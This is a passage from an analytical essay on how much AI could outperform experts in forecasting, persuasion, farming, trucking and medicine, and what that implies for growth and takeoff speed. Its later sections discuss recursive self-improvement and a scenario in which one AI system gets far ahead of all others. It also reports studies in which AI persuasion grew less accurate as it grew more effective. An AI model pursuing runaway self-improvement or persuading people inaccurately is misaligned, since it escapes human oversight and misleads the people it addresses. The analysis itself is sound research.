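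The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasts, so it would be a strange coincidence if human brains had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they meant people with modern tools and training, not unaided brains. They also said the limit isn't fixed, because better polls make elections easier to predict. They argued that huge amounts of computation don't improve forecasting as they do chess, so a well-trained team with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

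François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, has proposed a more general limit. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as the ratio at which someone converts information into results, with an "optimality bound" that nothing can exceed. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where more polishing barely changes a ball that is already nearly round. Chollet accepts that smart people haven't quite reached the bound and that machines are faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from ordinary computers and notes.

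Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, takes the idea seriously but thinks it overlooks the possibility that some patterns are not chaotic, yet are too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. Language seems to be like this, since AI learned to produce it even though linguists never wrote down all its rules. A team of people with computers could miss such patterns entirely, because its members have to break a problem into pieces small enough to discuss.

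If we know the true odds of an event, we can calculate how much of a forecast's error is unavoidable. A common accuracy score, where lower is better, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the best possible forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who says 50% scores 0.25. So the best possible score is only 0.01, or less than 5%, lower than the score of a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points.

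Such a small advantage is also hard to detect. The perfect forecaster's lead would reach two standard errors only after about 340 questions like this one.

### Forecasting contests in 2026

AI has caught up with very good forecasters much faster than many people expected. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and its seasonal cup is open to people and bots. AI systems took the top two places. The race was fairly close, at least in its later stages. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reproduces standings from August 20, in which the leading bot had 661 points and the best human had 621.

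The winner may have been lucky, as in the corn contests, so a comparison of teams is better evidence. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
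| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The result for summer 2026 was a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Choosing the right bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

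A tie or a narrow AI win fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not *meaningfully* outperform trained teams. But we would see the same tie if the bots were just passing the professionals in 2026 on their way to a much higher level. The bots gained about 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer, which could be chance. If better models still score close to zero in two or three years, that will be good evidence of a limit. If they lead by 20 points, as the professionals did in 2025, the prediction will have failed.

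Other evidence points in the same direction but is no more decisive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares current AI with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

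*The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, looked at questions where forecasters could see the current price on a prediction market. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than copying the price, and none demonstrably did better. We would expect this result if market prices were already close to the limit, or if there were too few questions to detect a small advantage.

These contests leave out the kind of forecast that decisions depend on most. A farmer deciding whether to sell corn in May wants to know what will happen if she sells and if she waits. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions but lists conditional forecasts like these as an open problem. They are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens.

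AI forecasters are also far cheaper. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Many businesses now rely on a manager's guess instead, and AI could help them catch up.

### Persuasion

The gap in persuasion looks much wider. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Professional canvassers have plenty of practice and find out at once whether someone gives, so this is a clear case of AI surpassing experienced people with good feedback.

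The result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that human persuaders are near the limit. If AI can triple the donations, the professionals were raising at most a third of what was possible. But the result doesn't quite refute their prediction about persuasion, which concerned getting people to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed a similar test, in which AI tried to get participants to give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily.

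Speed may explain some of this. In an earlier study, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was most persuasive when it packed its messages with factual claims, though the methods that made it more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. No human canvasser can recall dozens of relevant facts within seconds. Persuasion may be more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

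Higher donations are a different kind of gain from a larger harvest, because donors give up the money and other charities may receive less as a result.

### Beating the stock market

Better decisions can be worth a great deal to one investor. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), Ed deHaan and Suzie Noh of Stanford, with two colleagues, built an AI analyst that used only public information. They let it adjust the portfolios of US mutual funds from 1990 to 2020, as if it had been trading at the time. The real managers beat their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI's changes would have added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it did better than 93% of the managers over the whole period.

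The AI analyst's results are weaker evidence of a large gap than they seem, even though mutual funds are mature and fiercely competitive and managers' pay depends on results. Managers in 1990 had neither the methods nor the computing power that the AI analyst used. The analyst also had no competitors with the same tool. If every fund had owned it in 1990, they would all have tried to buy the same underpriced shares, and the prices would have risen until most of the profit was gone.

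Even the first fund to use such a tool would have made most of its extra money at other investors' expense. Suppose a share is worth $110 but sells for $100. A fund that spots the mistake and buys the share gains $10 that the seller gives up. The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that active investors as a group must earn the market's return before costs, because active and passive investors together own the whole market and passive investors earn its return. More accurate prices do benefit society, because money then flows to companies that can use it better. But that benefit could be much smaller than the fund's profit, and the fund's accounts don't show it.

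In a prediction market, a small advantage in accuracy can compound into a large profit. If an event has a 70% chance of happening but the market price implies 60%, a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 60 cents and is worth 70 cents on average. A trader who kept finding such bets, one after another, and staked a quarter of her money on each would typically turn $35 into $2 million after about 500 bets. In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a startup founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market.

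Alexander believes him, and the claim is arithmetically possible with only a modest advantage on each bet. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The advantage is also the same ten-point forecast error that changed the accuracy score by only 0.01. Nearly all of the $2 million would have come from the traders on the other side of the bets.

### Cooling and scheduling at Google

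Industrial systems offer a cleaner test of how much can be gained from better decisions, because saving electricity doesn't take it from a rival. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its AI had cut the energy used to cool a Google data center by up to 40%. The AI relied on readings from existing sensors, so the gain came from better choices about how to run the pumps, chillers and cooling towers. In 2018, after letting the AI control cooling directly, Google reported average savings of about 30%.

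The 40% cut in cooling energy comes to less than 2% of a data center's total electricity use. DeepMind equated it to a 15% cut in overhead, the electricity used for everything except computing, and Google's overhead was then about 12% of the electricity its computers used. Other buildings seem to have had less waste to remove. When Jerry Luo and colleagues tested a similar method on the cooling systems of two commercial sites in 2022, it saved 9% at one and 13% at the other.

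AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improved a system that experts had already tuned for many years, the one that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if its processor is half idle, so a poor match between jobs and machines wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and revise computer programs, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. It found a short rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

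For Google, 0.7% of $100 billion of equipment is a lot of money, $700 million. But 0.7% is a small amount of decision headroom, though it is only a minimum because a later system might find a better rule. Job scheduling gives engineers fast, precise feedback on a huge number of similar decisions, and they had used it well. Cooling probably had more waste because every building is different and its operators can't safely try thousands of settings.

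AlphaEvolve also made one important part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. As with cooling, a large improvement in one component produced a small improvement in the whole. To work out what a superhuman system adds to a business, we multiply its gain on a task by that task's share of the total cost.

### What decides the size of the gap

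In Go, both players can see the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so in principle every loss is avoidable. In most other work, some losses come from uncertainty that no one can remove. That uncertainty limits a corn grower, who has to plant before knowing the summer's weather, more than a doctor whose patient's records already contain the evidence.

The number of linked decisions matters because people can look only a little way ahead. A Go move affects a hundred later ones, and sending a truck to Nevada affects which loads it can take all week. A corn grower makes perhaps a few dozen important choices a year, and many of them can be judged separately. Dispatch should therefore have the most room for improvement of the three trades, yet there was no proof that the Schneider model beat the company's dispatchers. One reason may be that new orders keep arriving at random, so a plan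 for Thursday is often worthless by Tuesday. Long chains of decisions favor a machine only if later events are reasonably predictable.

Who keeps the gain from better decisions depends on whether rivals respond. Once rivals can all buy the same system, it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others. The remaining gain is what the better decisions save or produce, such as fewer empty miles or more accurate share prices. In trucking, competition will pass most of the saving on to customers. Diseases mostly don't respond. A tumor doesn't become harder to find because a better radiologist is looking for it, so patients keep the benefit even when every hospital has the same AI.

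## What do the gaps imply for economic growth?

Economists usually start from a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978 to turn a gap in one trade into a figure for national output. When an industry becomes more productive, total output rises by roughly the size of the improvement times the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The theorem also applies to losses. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2%.

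The theorem uses sales because a better-run business also saves on what it buys. US farms sold a little over $500 billion of crops and animals in 2024. If they had produced the same amount with 10% less of every input, they would have freed about $50 billion of land, labor, fuel and fertilizer for other uses. Farms' own contribution to GDP is less than half of their sales, and a calculation based on that contribution would miss the savings on fuel and fertilizer.

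### Farming, trucking and health care

Farm sales equal about 1.8% of US GDP. Truck freight, which the American Trucking Associations valued at $906 billion in 2024, equals about 3.1%, and health spending about 18%. The table multiplies each of these percentages by a low, middle and high gain from better decisions.

| | Share of GDP | Gain in the industry | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1.8% | 4%, 10% or 27% | 0.07%, 0.18% or 0.49% |
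| Trucking | 3.1% | 1%, 3% or 5% | 0.03%, 0.09% or 0.16% |
| Health care | 18% | 2%, 8% or 21% | 0.36%, 1.4% or 3.8% |
| Total | 23% | | 0.5%, 1.7% or 4.4% |

The low and middle figures for farming come from the likely gap between well-run crop farms and their best peers, and the high figure comes from taking the North American efficiency score at face value. For trucking, 1% is about what UPS saved through better routes, and 5% is the fairly generous estimate for dispatch, routing and driving together. For health care, 2% is a guess, 8% comes from average hospital scores adjusted for sicker patients, and 21% comes from average scores without that adjustment.

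Health care provides more than three-quarters of the total in every case, and its figures are the least reliable. Hospital scores are weak evidence about doctors' decisions. Statisticians also measure health care largely by the treatments patients receive, so a hospital that caught more heart attacks could save lives without adding much to GDP. Dropping useless tests would at first only reduce spending, and output would rise once the staff and machines had something more useful to do.

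The theorem is reliable only for small changes. If food prices halved, people wouldn't eat twice as much, so farming's share of spending would shrink and each further improvement in farming would be worth less.

### A one-time gain

If better decisions raised the output of the whole economy by 25%, spread evenly over ten years, they would add about 2.3 percentage points to growth each year. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year would grow by 4.3% for a decade, then go back to 2%.

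| Year | Output without the gain | Output with the gain | Growth in the following year, with the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 110 | 123 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 122 | 152 | 2% |
| 20 | 149 | 186 | 2% |
| 30 | 181 | 226 | 2% |

This is a level effect. The economy stays 25% larger, which in the United States would be worth more than $7 trillion a year, but its growth rate returns to what it was before because correcting a mistake raises output only once.

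A 25% gain in GDP is high but not absurd. Total business sales in the United States are about 1.75 times GDP, because one firm's product is often another's input, and savings add up along the supply chain. Raising GDP by 25% would therefore take an average improvement of about 14% across all industries. In the middle case, the average for farming, trucking and medicine, weighted by size, is 7.5%. If every other industry had as much room for improvement, GDP would rise by about 13%, which would add 1.3 points to annual growth for a decade. The low case would give about 4% and the high case about 34%. These figures are rough because three industries are not a representative sample of the economy.

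In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. A country that becomes twice as rich in 15 years grows by only 4.7% a year, so they regard even 4–5% growth as massive. Some people in the AI industry expect far more, and Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei has suggested 10–15%. To lift growth from 2% to 10% for ten years, better decisions alone would have to make GDP more than twice what it would otherwise have been, and even the high case falls far short of that.

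### Moving resources between firms

An economy can also waste resources even when every manager decides well. If an extra worker adds $100,000 a year at one factory and $60,000 at another, moving a worker from the second to the first raises output by $40,000 a year. This waste is called misallocation, and researchers have also found it among Ugandan farms.

In the best-known estimates, from 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow calculated that manufacturers in China could produce 30–50% more from the same inputs, and those in India 40–60% more, if capital and labor were allocated as well as in the United States. Removing all misallocation from US manufacturing would have raised its output by about 43% in 1997. Klenow, Mark Bils and Cian Ruane later found that correcting for measurement error reduced the potential US gain by 60%. Applied to the 1997 figure, that correction would leave a gain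 of about 17%.

This 17% overlaps with the gain from better decisions within firms, so adding the two would count some of the same gain twice. Suppose two farms use the same inputs, and one grows 100 tons while the other grows 80. Teaching the second farmer to match the first adds 20 tons. Giving the second farm's land and equipment to the better farmer also adds 20 tons, but doing both still adds only 20.

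The causes also differ. Capital may be in the wrong factory because of a tax, a zoning rule or a state-owned bank that lends to favored firms. A system that advises one firm can't change any of these, though one that helped banks judge borrowers might move some money to better uses.

### Where the forecasts get their growth

The best-known low forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 applied Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries. He multiplied the share of the economy made up of tasks AI could affect, the share of those tasks worth automating within ten years, the cost saving on each, and labor's share of costs. The result was a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of two later forecasts, whose definitions differ slightly.

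| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those it takes on | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

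Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their 80% means that a task's cost falls by 55%.

These forecasts are based mainly on cheaper labor, and better decisions affect them only by lowering costs. Acemoglu took his 27% from early studies of call-center workers and writers, in which part of the gain came from weaker workers catching up with stronger ones. But the formula leaves out the benefit of a better crop plan that takes no less time to write.

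Acemoglu has barely changed his view. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he now expects a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with AI profitably taking over about 5% of tasks. He accepts that AI able to do almost everything people can do would bring much larger gains, but doubts it is close. His estimate looks too low in late 2026 because it depends on savings measured with 2023 chatbots and on very limited adoption.

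Updating only the cost saving can instead overstate the gain. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates from experiments with successive models to a 175% productivity gain per task, which its formula turns into about 20% for the economy. But the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, and a worker who gets 175% more done cuts the cost of a task by 64%. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's allowance for tasks not worth automating. With both changes the gain falls below 2%, so the speed of adoption matters as much as the ability of the models.

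*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives much larger numbers in its extreme scenario. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. GDP is 32% larger than it would be without AI, compared with 1.6% and 8.3% in the milder scenarios (Brown, 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*). Productivity gains account for less than half of the 32%. Most of the rest has to come from more capital, since fewer people are working.

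Economists as a group expect a much smaller effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5%, with an 80% range in 2050 of 1% to 7%.

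The extra point of growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, as much as the one-time gain in the earlier example. In their written reasons, the economists mostly cited slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, an aging population and work that still needs people. They thought AI could add most to growth by speeding up research. Those who expected the fastest growth also pointed to scientific breakthroughs.

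The data so far can't settle the matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI has had little effect on national productivity and attributes the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. The review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman see signs of AI's effect in the figures. It also describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which over 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

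### Weak links

Large gains in one kind of work may do little for the economy if other kinds don't improve. The economist William Baumol made this point in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and construction no faster, the economy may only double, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings. Computers are a real example. As *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes, desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

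Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into a growth model. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They use 0.3. When σ is below one, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

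(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would add only about 18%. That result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The gain is 50% if σ is 0.5, and output more than triples if σ is 0.75.

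The 18% also excludes any other work the displaced cognitive workers might do. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the labor in those jobs would double and the same model would give a gain of about 48%. But accountants, for example, would not be as productive as existing electricians, so the gain is probably between 18% and 48%.

Jones and Tonetti forecast growth with a model in which machines keep improving and take over more tasks, including research tasks. If this continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the current trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 in the model, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to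 economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that automation will come sooner than this and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

The model's estimates of past growth are more relevant to better decisions than its forecasts are. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in US private business since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had taken over no new tasks. People getting better at their own tasks, together with everything else that doesn't come from machines, contributed roughly nothing. Better management of the same equipment should mostly count as part of this non-machine contribution, so it has apparently done little for long-run growth. Farming is a partial exception, with a non-machine contribution of up to 1.5% a year.

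This evidence is suggestive but shaky, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the contribution for private business could be as high as 1.1% a year. A small contribution in the past also doesn't show that little improvement was available. Professional Go players improved suddenly after decades of little progress.

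Weak links could even make good decisions more valuable. As machine-made goods become cheap, spending shifts toward work that still needs people, such as nursing, so those industries get a larger weight under Hulten's theorem. Scheduling nurses 5% better adds more to GDP when health care is 30% of the economy than when it is 18%.

### Other ways AI could raise output

The best argument against a low estimate is that better judgment may be the least important benefit of AI. Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that machines could transform productivity without being much smarter than people. He points out that birth rates limit the number of human minds, but companies can add artificial ones by building more data centers. Each copy costs money to run, but it doesn't take decades to raise and train. A clinic that can't afford a specialist might be able to afford an AI system that is as good as one.

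Weak links also limit the gains from copying AIs. In Jones and Tonetti's model, doubling the amount of cognitive work, with everything else unchanged, would add about 14% to GDP. An infinite amount would add 18%, so further copies would add very little until machines could also do physical work, which Smith expects robots to do.

Smith also thinks AI could help weak firms catch up with strong ones. Much of what makes a company good is small tricks that nobody has written down. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimeter high. According to Smith, no single employee could explain how the firm does it. A rival could record its own workers and machines in detail, let AI suggest hundreds of small changes, and keep the ones that work. This would close part of the gap to the best peer, but it relies on new sensors and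 experiments, so only some of the gain would be decision headroom.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI advice helps weaker performers catch up with stronger ones. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. Less experienced agents gained 30–35%, and the most skilled gained almost nothing. But in a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, advice from GPT-4 had no detectable effect on average profits. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weak performers did 8–10% worse. The results may differ because support agents handle similar problems all day and their assistant had learned from their best colleagues, while business owners had to work out which advice suited their business.

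Faster invention is the channel most able to change the growth rate itself. Smith thinks AI could open new areas of science by using patterns too complicated for people to grasp. If such discoveries added one percentage point to annual growth, their cumulative effect would exceed a one-time gain of 25% after about 23 years and continue to grow. Growth could rise further if AI also sped up research on AI.

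### The work that stays human

The work that must stay human limits how much AI could add by replacing labor. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a calculation can't make the whole finish sooner than the part that stays slow. Likewise, if a fraction f of the work must stay human, and machines do the rest instantly and for free, people can produce at most 1/f times as much. The limit is twice as much if half the work stays human, and ten times if a tenth does.

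Time-use studies seem to give a value for f. Christine Sinsky and colleagues (2016) found that the 57 American doctors they observed spent 27% of the working day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. If only the time with patients still needs a doctor, each doctor could treat up to 3.7 times as many people.

However, timing doctors' work doesn't measure how much of their time patients need. Some visits could be shorter without harming anyone, and a sensible health system might abolish some paperwork even without AI. Legal requirements can also be a poor guide to how much human time is needed. A radiologist may have to sign every report, but signing takes seconds, so the rule hardly limits how much faster the work could go. Humans may also keep doing some tasks only for as long as patients prefer it.

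The least human time that a job requires is therefore mostly unknown, and any exact ceiling based on current habits is a guess. Economists could narrow it down with frontier methods, comparing clinics that get equally good results to find which use the fewest hours of doctors' time per patient. That would show the lowest figure anyone has achieved, but it would miss reductions that no clinic has tried.

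Even a high value of f allows far more growth than better decisions seem to. If a quarter of all work had to stay human and the economy took 20 years to reach the fourfold limit, growth would be about 7 percentage points higher each year. Better decisions would add 1.3 points a year for ten years, according to the middle estimate.

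## What do the gaps imply for the steepness of takeoff?

A steep takeoff can mean that AI abilities rise fast, or that their effects on the economy do. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* treats these separately, because the economic effects depend mostly on deployment, adoption and other bottlenecks. The two can easily diverge, as they did in 2026, when AI models improved quickly but Federal Reserve staff found little effect on national productivity. The small gaps in farming and trucking are evidence about economic effects, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI abilities will rise, which depends partly on how well AI can do AI research.

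### The argument from small gaps

One argument for a gradual takeoff goes like this:

1. In most work, experts already make close to the best decisions possible with the information they have.
2. An AI that goes from human to superhuman ability can therefore improve results only a little.
3. The effects of superhuman AI will therefore grow gradually.

The claim about experts holds up fairly well in trucking and on well-run crop farms. Better decisions seem to be worth at most about 5% of costs in trucking and 4% to 15% of revenue on those farms. The claim looks weaker in medicine. Even a whole profession can be further from its limit than it seems, as professional Go players were.

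Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks civilization is much less efficient overall than its best markets. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argues that known improvements can go unused for years if nobody who could make them would benefit. One of his examples is an intravenous formula that American hospitals gave to babies who couldn't digest food. The soybean oil in it damaged their livers, and doctors had reported better results with fish oil for years before US regulators approved it in 2018. The example is good evidence of waste, but a smarter adviser might not have prevented that waste, because specialists already knew about the alternative.

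Superhuman AI could add a lot even if experts' decisions are already near the best possible, because it could also bring driverless trucks and new drugs.

A small gain could also arrive quickly. The middle estimate of a 13% rise in GDP from better decisions is based on the gain being spread over ten years, which adds 1.3 percentage points to growth each year. If every firm adopted the AI within two years, it would add more than six points in each of those years. Small gaps limit the total effect, but how steeply it rises depends on the speed of adoption, so the argument for a gradual takeoff also needs the premise that adoption will be slow.

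### What ten times more computing power buys

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has tried to estimate how far AI could surpass the best humans. Its *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from a tenth of the chips, effective compute has risen tenfold.

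Redwood guesses that each tenfold increase would let a developer run three times as many copies of a system, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. The standard deviation measures the spread of ability among people in a profession. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above the median does better than 84% of them, someone four above ranks about 63rd, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person. A system that ranked 63rd would therefore overtake the best person after one more tenfold increase.

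The 1.2 estimate comes partly from exam results. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 and had perhaps 10 to 30 times its effective compute. Redwood says the estimate has "huge error bars", and exams are an imperfect guide to professional work.

Redwood also guesses that effective compute could grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. By the same rule, systems that started slightly below the best humans would end up about six standard deviations above them, which would be a very steep takeoff in abilities.

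The effect on a corn farm could still be tiny. Suppose an expert's nitrogen rate is 10% off, which costs $3.20 an acre in the earlier example. Suppose also that each standard deviation of extra ability halves the error, a figure made up for illustration.

| Effective compute | Ability above the expert (standard deviations) | Remaining loss per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0 | $3.20 |
| 10 times | 1.2 | $0.61 |
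| 100 times | 2.4 | $0.11 |
| 1,000 times | 3.6 | $0.02 |

Each step raises ability by the same amount, but the first step brings in most of the money. All later progress, however fast, adds at most 61 cents an acre.

AI research may not flatten out like this. Redwood points out that the best researchers at an AI company seem to be much better than the median one at getting results from a given amount of computing power. If skill still matters that much at the top of the human range, it probably matters for some distance beyond. But six standard deviations is more than the distance from the median to the best human, so Redwood thinks returns could drop sharply just past the human range.

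### Can AI progress feed itself?

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key question is how much a gain in machine intelligence helps to produce further gains. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. Such a reaction dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to fewer than one new neutron, and grows until someone stops it if the average is above one.

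For AI, k is the further improvement that each unit of improvement in AI systems makes possible. If k is 0.5, one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and the total approaches two. The total is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, so a k of 0.9 gives a total of ten. When k is 1 or above, the total has no limit.

Speed also depends on the delay between rounds. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it needed the small share of neutrons that atoms release late. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves its own software resembles the fast case, while one that must wait for new chip factories resembles the slow one.

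Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If k is below 1, progress fizzles, because each step takes exponentially more computing power and the easy discoveries run out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, a view he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, one system could get far ahead of all others.

His argument for the last outcome starts with evolution, which did not need exponentially more time to produce each large gain in human ancestors' intelligence. An AI could also use its discoveries to enlarge or speed up its own brain, which people have never been able to do. He also thinks people pool their intelligence poorly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Copies of an AI that share what they learn might cooperate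 better. But evolution and one chess game are loose guides to machine learning.

We can't estimate k from farms or trucking companies, because their output doesn't make anyone better at producing intelligence. AI research is also much younger than either trade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Technical progress raised output on Austrian crop farms by 2.2% a year, and at that rate a 700-fold gain would take about 300 years. The GPT-2 gain was in technology, so it doesn't measure decision headroom, but it suggests that AI researchers were far from a limit in 2019.

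Some parts of AI research do have limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. AI might progress quickly on such parts and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches gives the farmer a quick gain but can't harvest the rest of the tree.

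Research on farming is more relevant to k than farming itself. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that, by one measure, research on corn seed had grown more than twentyfold since 1969, while corn yields rose at a roughly constant rate. Computer chips and other old industries show the same pattern. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. AI could supply that effort if each improvement in the models raised research productivity enough.

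Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

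By this estimate, the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs to make AI research explode (k = 0.6). At that strength, it could eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. The estimate is rough, though, and a moderate increase in AI's usefulness to researchers would push the loop over the threshold.

They also warn that the acceleration could be narrow. AI might become superb at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but improve much more slowly at work that is hard to check. It could redesign its own training software in a week but still have to wait until autumn to learn whether its planting advice was right.

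### Jones's model of research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti), offers a way to estimate how much AI could speed up research in any field. It treats research as a set of tasks. In this model, AI's effect depends on what share of the tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

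Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on analysis and 50 on experiments. AI makes the analysis 100 times faster and leaves the experiments unchanged. The project now takes 50.5 days, so research goes 1.98 times as fast. If the analysis took no time at all, the project would still take 50 days, and research would go twice as fast.

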